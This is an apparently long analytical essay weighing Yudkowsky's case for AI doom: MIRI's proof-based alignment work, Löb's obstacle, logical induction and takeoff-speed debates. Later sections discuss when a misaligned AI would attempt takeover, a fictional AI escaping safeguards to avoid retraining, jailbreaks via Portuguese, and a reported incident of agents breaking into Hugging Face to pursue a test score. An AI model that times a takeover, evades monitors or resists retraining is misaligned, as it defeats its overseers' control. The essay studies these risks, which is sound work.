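Yudkowsky objected to neural networks partly because he wanted instead an AI designed so that people could prove something about its goals. His institute worked towards this for years and then gave up. In 2022 he wrote that he wasn't asking for "provable" alignment. Some readers conclude that he had lowered his standards. Others think proof was the only way he had ever seen for humanity to survive, so the institute's failure made him more certain of doom.

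### A million rewrites

The institute's researchers wanted a guarantee about what an AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself. None of them expected to prove that everything it did would turn out well. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the difference with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. You couldn't tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it was going to win, but you might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

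An AI needs to take special care when rewriting itself, because if it damages its goals, it will judge the result by the damaged goals and may see nothing to repair. It can recover from most other mistakes, such as a failed tactic, by learning from them and trying something else.

They imagined an AI making a million changes to its code, one after another. Suppose each change has an independent chance ε of corrupting the goal. The chance that the goal survives n changes is

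(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If an AI goes through a million changes, each with a one-in-a-million risk of losing its original goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If the risk per change is one in 100,000, the goal survives about once in 22,000 attempts. For the goal to survive 99.9% of the time, the risk has to be about one in a billion, and nobody could confirm a figure that low by testing changes and counting failures.

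Yudkowsky (2006) described a method that chip designers already used for this kind of problem. To check a chip with 155 million transistors, which they can't patch after they sell it, engineers choose the intermediate steps of a proof, one program fills in the details, and a much simpler program verifies every line. This makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten. He thought an AI might be able to invent its own improvements and also prove that they kept its goals intact.

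The calculation assumes that errors accumulate. An AI could keep a copy of its original goals and restore them if they drifted, but this works only if the part that checks for drift also survives each rewrite. It could also make far fewer changes, but it might then fall behind less careful competitors.

### What Fred would want

Preserving an AI's goal is useful only if the goal was good to begin with. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided Friendly AI into three tasks: keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and specifying goals in a way that didn't accidentally wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky called the last task the hard part. An AI that had learned to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces while preserving its goal perfectly.

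He thought the first task was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". His institute later spent years on it, and it turned out to be harder than he had thought.

Yudkowsky's answer to the second task was coherent extrapolated volition. He introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do for humanity what a well-informed friend would do for Fred. It would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. It would also consider how people would influence one another as they grew wiser, and act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

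The AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake we have, but not filling our lives with cheesecake now. If humanity's wishes were too unclear, the early AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

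Yudkowsky didn't claim to know how to build such an AI. He wrote that ordinary programming would be hopeless, and that designers would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolation. He also warned that arguing about what the AI should want was like planning the victory party before the revolution. In item 24 of his 2022 list, he rejects two plans, the first of which is this one, so it still only describes success, roughly as it did in 2004.

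### Why an AI can't simply trust its own proofs

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft called "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor much like itself, which builds another, and so on, like tiles across a floor.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules that covers at least basic arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action will achieve its goal. Now it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because the successor will face situations that the parent hasn't foreseen. So it needs a general guarantee. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs, and would therefore like to establish, for every statement P of the form "this action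 achieves the goal", that

if T proves P, then P is true.

Anyone who trusts T would agree. But the agent has to prove it inside T, and the logician Martin Löb showed in a theorem published in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P itself.

The proof is short given Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding the assumption that P is false to T gives a new system. This system can prove that T doesn't prove P, since P is false. It can also prove that if T doesn't prove P, then adding the assumption that P is false leads to no contradiction, because such a contradiction would amount to a proof of P in T. The new system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that assuming P is false leads to a contradiction in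 T, so T proves P.

An agent that could prove its general guarantee could thus prove, for every possible action, that the action achieves its goal, so it would approve any action, including destroying itself. If T is consistent, the agent can't prove the guarantee, so by its own rule it can't approve the successor.

An AI could instead build a successor that uses a slightly weaker system. If T₅ is T₄ plus the assumption that whatever T₄ proves is true, an agent using T₅ can trust a successor using T₄. That successor can trust one using T₃ in the same way, but the fifth successor uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker system for the next one to use. An AI that planned a million rewrites would need a million levels, and each rewrite would leave it able to prove slightly less.

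Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. Yudkowsky described an agent that wants somebody to press a button eventually. It proves that its successor will make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the Löbian obstacle but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They also left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it is uncertain about the world, as any real agent would be.

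None of this shows that an AI can't keep its goals. People trust their colleagues, and trust themselves to behave sensibly tomorrow, without proof. An unfriendly AI that insisted on proof would also face the obstacle when it tried to improve itself. But the result was a setback for the original programme, because the difficulty appeared even in a toy world where the designers had specified the goal exactly.

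### Betting on digits of pi

An agent that can't prove its successor's reasoning is sound might still be able to assign a high probability to its being sound. The mathematician Paul Christiano was working on probabilities for mathematical statements after a MIRI workshop in November 2012. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published "Logical Induction", probably the programme's best-known result.

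Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would give a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular distant digit of pi is 7. But someone who hasn't had time to calculate that digit should say about 10%. Garrabrant's team wanted to know what makes such guesses reasonable.

"Logical Induction" uses an imaginary market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Suppose the price of a share in "this digit is 7" stays at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell those shares, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average profit of 20 cents on each. Logical induction sets prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount,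 so the prices of these shares have to move towards 10 cents.

The team proved that a computer program can do this in principle. Its probabilities settle over time, and it can learn a pattern long before anyone proves why the pattern holds. It eventually assigns high probability to its own axioms producing no contradiction within any given number of steps, and it largely trusts the probabilities it will assign later. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the program can be highly confident in these claims without proving them.

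The program is far too slow to use, and its good behaviour comes in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. More seriously, it produces beliefs but no method for acting on them. An agent choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it took the one it ends up rejecting. A market handles such questions badly, because bets that depend on something that never happens are called off. Even with a better theory of belief, researchers still wouldn't know how to specify a goal that is safe to pursue, which Yudkowsky had called the hard part.

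### From open problems to an alarm

In their 2010 statement, Yudkowsky and colleagues said it wasn't their job to predict whether the arrival of superintelligence would go well or badly. They thought trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

Their confidence in their plan was most visible in October 2013, when two of them defended it to three sceptical outsiders. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of the meeting. Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors where to give, had called the meeting because he kept hearing complaints about MIRI's strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

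Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and narrower algorithms. He thought anyone who cared about safety from the start would build something very different. MIRI therefore knew it was working on a design others were unlikely to choose.

Amodei asked whether a visual system trained like a neural network would make an otherwise Friendly AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to include one if people understood its learning algorithm and the system only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried about learned parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself. He thought designers could put ordinary components into a Friendly architecture but probably couldn't add Friendliness to a finished patchwork. Steinhardt thought building safety in from the beginning would require the least research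 but a great deal of persuasion, while more research would let people add it later.

In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, announced that MIRI had been pursuing new research directions since 2017. These included a search for foundations of AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. He called the general aim "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about these subjects without talking nonsense. Proofs about self-rewriting AIs were no longer central to the plan, but MIRI still hoped for a mind that its designers understood. It would keep most of the results private, for fear of helping others build dangerous systems sooner.

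MIRI reported in its December 2020 update that this work had gone slowly. Soares said it had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They didn't know whether to blame their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or the ideas themselves. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

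On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke but quotes its claim that survival "is unattainable". The 2022 list followed about two months later.

In its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI ranked policy first, communication second and research third. It considered alignment research very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. According to its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. It was still doing a small amount of alignment work, but asked for money mainly to warn people and to help governments design a halt.

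### A lower bar or a lost route

In MIRI's later edition of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky denies that he wants provable alignment, perfect alignment with human values or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He says he'll accept any method that works. If he once demanded proof, this is a much weaker demand.

The 2013 transcript suggests that Yudkowsky never demanded proof for its own sake. Steinhardt thought he distrusted statistical guarantees, but Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them when their assumptions held. If someone had drawn a thousand good balls from a barrel, he would trust the next one to be good, provided it came from the same barrel in the same way. (The rule used earlier for the red and white balls gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that it would be bad.) According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he would have been happy with a statistical guarantee of 99.999%. But he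 doubted that testing could reach even 90%, because a superintelligence would work in conditions that no test had covered, like a ball drawn from a different barrel.

He accepted much worse odds in 2022, but he doesn't think this makes the task much easier. In 2013 he said that anyone who could honestly get to 90% could get to 99.99999% with slightly more effort, and he later said much the same about getting the risk below 5%. Both times he thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting a real guarantee of any size. So the first reading is correct that he relaxed his terms, but he didn't go from caring about proof to caring only about survival.

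The evidence for the second reading is stronger. In an online argument from about the time of the meeting, Yudkowsky denied that he and his colleagues were perfectionists. He said he had analysed the problem and could think of no way to have any chance of success without doing certain things, such as preventing small risks from accumulating over many rewrites. He added that people who settle for a design they think has a 40% chance of working actually have almost no chance, because they will never examine it closely enough to find its flaws.

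If he believed that, losing the approach should have made him much more pessimistic. But although he knew of no other route, he didn't claim that none was possible. In 2006 he had called proof "one way" for an AI to stay stable. In 2013 he said somebody might find a technique for turning an arbitrary powerful system into a Friendly one, though he thought it too optimistic to count on this. Muehlhauser had other reasons for doing the mathematics, including that it attracted very able people and taught MIRI things about strategy that it couldn't learn without doing the research.

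The dates also suggest that Yudkowsky gave up on more than proof. MIRI had moved beyond the proof programme by 2018 without declaring the situation hopeless. The bleakest statements came after it had also lost confidence in finding another kind of AI that people could understand. The second reading is therefore close to the truth if "proof" stands for the whole effort to build an understandable AI.

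To see how much the loss should change an estimate, let a be the chance that a design people understand works in time, and b the chance that anything else does. If the two are independent,

P(survival) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose a was 30%. If b is 5%, losing the first route lowers the chance of survival from about 34% to 5%. If b is 40%, the chance falls from 58% to 40%, which is far from certain doom. MIRI's disappointments are evidence about a, but near-certain doom requires a very small b, and support for that has to come from the arguments about training and opacity.

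The demand for proof counts as dropped by the test used for the other premises, because no step of the later case uses it. If proof were necessary, the lack of one would almost be enough to show that everyone dies. Yudkowsky no longer says proof is necessary, so he needs separate reasons to think that methods without it will fail, and most of the 2022 list consists of such reasons.

### What one group's failure shows

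Critics can go further and deny that much can be learned about the problem from MIRI's failure. Shane Legg made the main point in 2008, long before MIRI failed, in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's essays. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his realising that he had to stop and admit he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI. Legg replied that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small group among many and was working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

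If Legg was right, the group would probably have failed even if the problem could be solved. If we start with a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in time, and give a group like MIRI a 10% chance of solving it if so, MIRI's failure lowers the 50% only to about 47%. If we had given MIRI a 60% chance instead, its failure would lower the figure to 29%.

Yudkowsky answered Legg that research on Friendliness is a kind of AI research, restricted to designs that stay stable, because Friendliness isn't a module to add to an AI. He also said that nobody can see what the problem requires while watching the competition. This is a reason to do the work properly, but it doesn't make the group more likely to be first. Another commenter accepted Legg's reasoning and concluded, "then we're all doomed", which is close to what Yudkowsky said in 2022.

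MIRI was small. According to its fundraiser, it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, when its team was largest. It also kept much of its later research private. Its staff may have learned a lot from seeing exactly how that research failed, but outsiders can't check what they learned and should give it less weight.

A defender of MIRI could say that how an effort failed matters more than how many people failed at it. Löb's theorem would hold no matter how many mathematicians MIRI had employed. But the theorem limits agents that insist on proof, and most current approaches to aligning AI don't involve such agents. Thornley's approach to the shutdown problem, for example, drops an assumption MIRI made about the AI's preferences. It may not work on a superintelligence, but it shows that one group can get stuck because of an assumption another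 group doesn't need.

Yudkowsky thinks the rest of the field has done no better. In the list he says that safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field has no way to tell real progress from fake. If so, a great many people have failed, not just a few dozen. But if nobody can reliably recognise progress, he can't easily be sure there hasn't been any. Kraus similarly finds it hard to rule out that AI systems will soon be clever enough to help with alignment and still well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

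New researchers have also taken up formal guarantees. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed checking an AI's actions against a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. The checker would prove the actions safe, or at least put a limit on the probability of harm. Unlike MIRI's old plan, this one aims to guarantee results within the model and doesn't require anyone to know the AI's goals. It seems plausible for a system that runs a power grid, but much less so for one that does scientific research, because somebody would have to model everything its discoveries could lead to.

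Other researchers settle for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues categorized the arguments that could be used in a safety case for AI. Developers can argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that their controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted even though it could get past them. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as systems become more capable. A safety case for a superintelligence would need the third, which requires the kind of knowledge about an AI's goals that MIRI had hoped to get from proofs.

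## Whether the case needs a sudden rise in ability

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought an AI might far surpass human ability within weeks or even hours, which would leave people almost no time to learn from their mistakes. He now says his argument doesn't depend on such a jump. Clara Collier thinks it does, because slower progress would let people make some of their mistakes while AI was still too weak to kill everyone.

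### Interest on interest

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their blog in late 2008 about whether AI ability would rise suddenly, and Yudkowsky set out his main case on 1 and 2 December. He asked readers to imagine telling an AI to find a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming task, except that the AI itself stores and retrieves memories. If it finds a better method, it can install it and may then find the next improvement faster. Writing and science also helped people discover more, but their brains stayed much the same.

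He compared the difference to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and you spend the interest, you have received $500 after fifty years. If you use the interest to buy more bonds at the same rate, you have gained more than $11,600. What you earn in the first case grows in a straight line,

y = m · t,

where t is time and m sets the pace. In the second case, what you own grows in proportion to itself,

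dy/dt = m · y,

which gives exponential growth.

Yudkowsky didn't think either equation described a real AI. He expected self-improvement to stall or explode. For example, an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, may become 50% faster when run on itself, but then it has nothing left to improve. A nuclear reaction can die out or grow. If each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,700 in all before the reaction dies out. If each releases 1.0006, the reaction can keep growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky thought an AI would improve steadily at a speed people could follow only if the returns to its efforts diminished at exactly the right rate.

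He found some support in evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet evolving the human brain did not require steps that each took ten times as long as the one before. He inferred that better brain designs don't become drastically harder to find before human level, and he saw no reason why they would start to at exactly that level.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) added ways for an AI to speed up suddenly. Suppose an AI needs fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then takes over the internet's poorly defended computers. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster, it now needs five years, and each improvement will run on all the new hardware. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion in ability once an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

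Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast growth. Another asked how Yudkowsky could decline to calculate the speed and still rule out a rise that took six months. He answered that you can know a target is small without knowing where the asteroid will go, and that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". That is a fair answer if you know how small the target is, but he had only a rough argument for its size. The second reader also noted that people would do all the early work on the AI and it would depend on the human economy for some time after that. Both would tend to keep its progress on a human timescale, at least at first.

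A third reader suspected that an AI's program would be short and already efficient, and that nearly all of its mind would consist of learned numbers. The AI would then gain little by rewriting the program and might not understand the numbers. This describes today's neural networks well. A feedback loop is still possible, because an AI can help train a better successor instead of editing itself, but each round then takes as long as a training run.

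### Why Hanson expected company

Robin Hanson also expected growth to speed up. Judging by earlier transitions, such as the one to industry, he thought the world economy might begin to grow a hundred to a thousand times faster at some point in the next century, after a transition lasting several years. He said his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over "locality", the claim that one project could get far ahead of all the others.

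Hanson divided an AI into its architecture, the few features that everything else depends on, and its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or replace. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and companies share standards and learn from one another, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any one company getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a company would need a series of powerful architectural insights that its rivals lacked. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He saw no sign of so many insights in the AI research he knew.

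In 2010 Robin Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the people and businesses on it fit together, which nobody fully understands. Cities improve by getting many details right, so Hanson didn't expect a brilliant theory of cities to let one city suddenly outclass the rest, and he expected the same of minds.

Hanson also distrusted the mathematics of runaway growth. He wrote that dozens of things in an economy speed one another up, and the total still usually grows exponentially. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can go to infinity, but for that kind of growth to happen in reality, the feedback would have to be much stronger than everything working against it.

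Yudkowsky's best reply was that even if no AI got far ahead of the others, all of them together might get far ahead of people. If they didn't care about us, they could agree to remove us and share what we had. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would endanger those institutions. So his case for safety depends on both his forecast of growth and this claim about institutions, which is far more speculative, since people have often kept the rule of law among themselves while denying it to others.

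The industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies build systems of similar ability, and much of the improvement has come from more data and computing power. Yudkowsky can reply that he never expected anything different until AIs took over the research. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, he wrote that most AIs won't take off, and that a feedback loop can stall for a billion years if it produces too little. This makes his theory hard to test in advance. Hanson complained in the same comments that it was an open question which AIs would have the right kind of loop.

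Yudkowsky had already loosened his claim about speed. On 11 December 2008 he wrote that his core argument didn't require a rise in ability within a week, and that a two-year rise would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret for two years. By the end of the debate, his argument depended less on how fast the AI improved than on whether anybody else could respond in time.

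### Between the village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky had a second reason to expect a jump, which didn't require an AI to improve itself. In the 2006 chapter he wrote that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale that includes every possible mind, although people think of them as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. An AI could therefore improve at a constant rate, seem stupid for years, and then pass through the whole human range before anybody had adjusted. For example, if AI climbed ten units a year and the human range was one unit wide, it would cross that range in about five weeks.

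Collier counts this as a failed prediction because AI has spent plenty of time in the gap. Chatbots could write passable essays and computer programs by 2023, but for years afterwards they made mistakes that few adults would make.

Yudkowsky's original argument assumes that an AI's abilities rise together closely enough for it to cross the human range all at once. Different abilities have instead crossed it at different times. These systems knew more languages than Einstein and were worse than a child at some puzzles. Somebody could defend Yudkowsky by saying that they were therefore never at one point on the scale, but that also undermines his assumption. Researchers have used the interval to study these uneven systems, and most of what they know about cheating, concealment and strange goals in trained models comes from that work. The failed prediction doesn't rule out a later jump, but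 people have already had more practice than he led readers to expect.

### Items 3 and 15

In item 3 of his 2022 list, on the first critical try, Yudkowsky separates a dangerous level of intelligence from self-improvement, two ideas he had usually presented together. Some of his examples of dangerous intelligence involve an AI that improves itself or builds something smarter. Others don't, such as an AI that can design microscopic machines and has permission to build them, or one that can manipulate people like machinery and has any way of communicating with them.

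He accepted in the same item that people can first gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but he argued that they can't learn from a catastrophic error once they run a stronger system. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly the dangerous system arrives, because somebody would have to run it for the first time whether it came an afternoon or ten years after the previous one.

In item 15, Yudkowsky wrote that fast gains in ability "seem likely" and might simultaneously break many of the things that alignment depends on. A sudden rise would make the first critical try harder, because problems that might have appeared one by one would appear together. But even a slow rise wouldn't make a failed critical try survivable.

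He also used the first item to argue that AI won't stop at human level. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed everything people knew about the game after about a day. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but weaker evidence about how fast a general AI would improve. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a program can play millions of games quickly. A scientist often has to wait for an experiment, and may not know right away whether it succeeded.

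The premise counts as reworded. In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted a rise in ability that would take weeks or hours. By 2022 he said only that fast gains were likely, and he attributed most of the danger to something else.

### Collier, Harms and the asteroid

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains why many people find a gradual rise in ability reassuring. They expect to have time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, without needing to get everything right in advance. But many competing companies and countries would shape the outcome, so nobody would control it.

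A "gradual" rise in ability can still be very fast. Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, by which he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. By comparison, doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth.

In her 2025 review, Collier called fast takeoff central to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that extinction is nearly inevitable, and complained that they hardly defend it. She thought their claim that humanity gets only one shot assumed that present systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

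Max Harms disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional story can't improve itself much, and becomes vastly superhuman only after people have lost control. He said Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way to show that they didn't need the old assumption of a sudden rise in ability. He also thought continuous progress could be fast, since the AI 2027 forecast reaches an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

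His main example was an asteroid that astronomers find too late to try deflecting more than once. People already have spacecraft and useful knowledge, but they still get only one attempt. In the same way, he wrote, failures with weaker AIs let people practise on a related and probably easier task. He valued this practice and wanted to slow AI down partly to get more of it. But someone who has dealt with an AI that tried to take over and failed still has no experience with one that can succeed.

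Clara Collier replied in the comments, conceding that she had described the premise in the most extreme way and that her description wasn't accurate. She no longer claimed that the book needs a classic intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, because Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that the methods people learn on the earlier ones are certain to fail.

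Her evidence was the story, in which a company sets its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable finds a way round its safeguards and plans its escape. Another commenter answered that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable is the first to succeed, but some AI has to be first in any story of this kind, even if progress is smooth. The commenter also thought that the technical advances behind Sable were no stranger than those between two real generations of models. Collier asked why the lessons from earlier AIs' attempts wouldn't help to contain Sable if it only does more successfully what they had tried.

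### When an AI would make its move

Collier had another objection to the idea of a single shot. She doubted that every misaligned superintelligence would be able to take over the world, an ability Harms had made part of the definition of the dangerous system. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in these scenarios would need many slow experiments. A takeover would also depend on what people and other AIs did to stop it. She expected a wide range of abilities in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone.

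The length of that range matters less if AIs wait until they are past it. Suppose companies build four misaligned systems in turn, with a 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% chance of taking over if they try. If each tries as soon as it is built, people have about a 75% chance of surviving the first three attempts and can learn from them before the fourth system arrives. If the first three wait, people face the 60% risk having learned nothing from them. The book allows for this in a passage Harms quotes, where thousands of superhuman AIs around the world wait for the day when a change of strategy would succeed.

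Waiting is risky for an AI too. If it expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month, it may do better to attempt a takeover now, even with a poor chance of success, than to wait and lose the opportunity. An AI that cares only about its present task has no reason to wait for a better opportunity to take over. OpenAI's agents didn't wait before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company discovered the break-in. People could learn from that failed safeguard, as Collier would expect. But the agents were apparently pursuing a test score, so the episode doesn't show how an AI with larger ambitions would behave.

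### What people can learn from weaker systems

Harms doesn't think work on present AIs is useless, but he imagines Yudkowsky calling it "insufficient" because the problem is too hard for our civilisation even after a decade of smooth progress. Collier thinks it might be enough. They still disagree about how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

One commenter defended the book with an example from it. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 people could still get round the training by asking in Portuguese. The chatbots had learned a narrower rule than their developers intended, and a more capable AI might likewise escape a safeguard by thinking in ways that nobody had tested. Someone else imagined a model that learns to be sarcastic, watched by a monitor with no sense of humour that could understand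 each word but miss the meaning.

These are plausible ways for a safeguard to fail. But the gap in Portuguese didn't kill anyone, so people could find it and developers could then train the chatbots in Portuguese as well. Collier added that companies had fixed many past failures, and that others had happened because of commercial incentives rather than the technical difficulty of alignment. She also disliked the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and the "shallow tricks" people use to contain it, because she thought this wording made the AI sound certain to win without giving an argument that it would.

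Suppose alignment can go wrong in twenty independent ways, and any one that developers leave unfixed will be fatal in a superintelligence. If practice on weaker systems gives developers a 90% chance of fixing each, they have about a 12% chance of fixing all twenty. With a 99% chance for each, that rises to about 82%. So Harms can accept that most lessons carry over and still expect disaster. But he also has to assume that one remaining mistake is enough to cause disaster, and that developers couldn't contain its effects. If weaker AIs that people trust could catch some of the remaining mistakes, or if disaster required several safeguards to fail together, the odds would be much better.

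Nobody knows how many problems there really are or how likely each is to be fixed. Researchers could learn something about that likelihood by developing safeguards on one generation of models and testing them, unchanged, on the next. Collier's view would become more plausible if the safeguards usually kept working, and Yudkowsky's would if they failed whenever ability rose, even by a little. Neither result would settle what happens with the first AI able to win.

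### A quarter of the research

The term "recursive self-improvement" now covers much more than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky reserved it for an AI that rewrites its own thinking, and he objected when people used it for humanity's invention of farming. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for everything from AI that helps human researchers slightly to AI that does most of the research, and in that broad sense recursive self-improvement has begun.

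Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The highest score was about 126 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. It rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, so progress has been fairly steady since the 2024 speedup, with no sign yet of a feedback loop that makes each year much faster than the last. However, a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger, and a steady rise could still carry AI past an important threshold.

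Anthropic has looked at the loop more directly. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The company did not find that its pace of progress had doubled for any sustained period.

These two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. If AI did a share s of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would go

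1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. With s at 26%, that is only about 1.35 times. Leading a piece of work isn't the same as finishing it instantly, and AI also helps with the work that people lead, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows why AI can take over a quarter of the research without doubling its speed.

By the same formula, however, a smooth rise in AI's share of the work could produce a sudden rise in the pace of research near the end. Research would go twice as fast when AI did half of the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. On the other hand, more AI researchers can't make an experiment finish sooner if it has to run for a month on all the available computers. If AI can't shorten a tenth of the work, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's old prediction depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't shorten, which the present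 figures don't show.

### Doom at a walking pace

Someone who thinks sudden and gradual rises in ability are equally likely, and puts the chance of doom at 99% if the rise is sudden, needs to put it at about 91% if the rise is gradual to reach 95% overall. If they put it at 60% for a gradual rise, their overall figure would be about 80%.

Yudkowsky and Harms can therefore do without a sudden rise, but only if they think a gradual one would help very little. Harms is right that people can't repeat the test of running an AI able to take over, but as Collier points out, this alone doesn't tell us how likely they are to fail it. Patients usually survive a surgeon's first operation, for example, because of what the surgeon learned beforehand.

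## Trusting a causal model over the record of similar cases

The first critical try looks survivable when compared to a surgeon's first operation, but much less so when compared to the first launch of a new rocket. Yudkowsky distrusts both comparisons because he thinks superhuman AI is so unlike anything before it that we can learn little from past successes and failures, and have to reason from how it would work. Robin Hanson thinks people who reason this way about unfamiliar things are usually wrong, however good their reasons sound.

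### Christmas shopping and a late textbook

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members guessed that they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken at least seven years. The expert had guessed two years like everyone else despite knowing this, and the team ended up taking eight years.

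People take the inside view when they forecast by imagining the steps of their own project, and the outside view when they forecast from how similar projects turned out. Those similar projects are the reference class.

*Planning Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2007) advised people making plans to take the outside view, which means asking how long similar work took and believing the answer, even though it ignores everything special about their own case. In one study it described, only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. Planning in more detail didn't help. In another experiment, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Yudkowsky attributed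 the optimism to people imagining everything going to plan, even when asked for a realistic forecast.

### When the causes change

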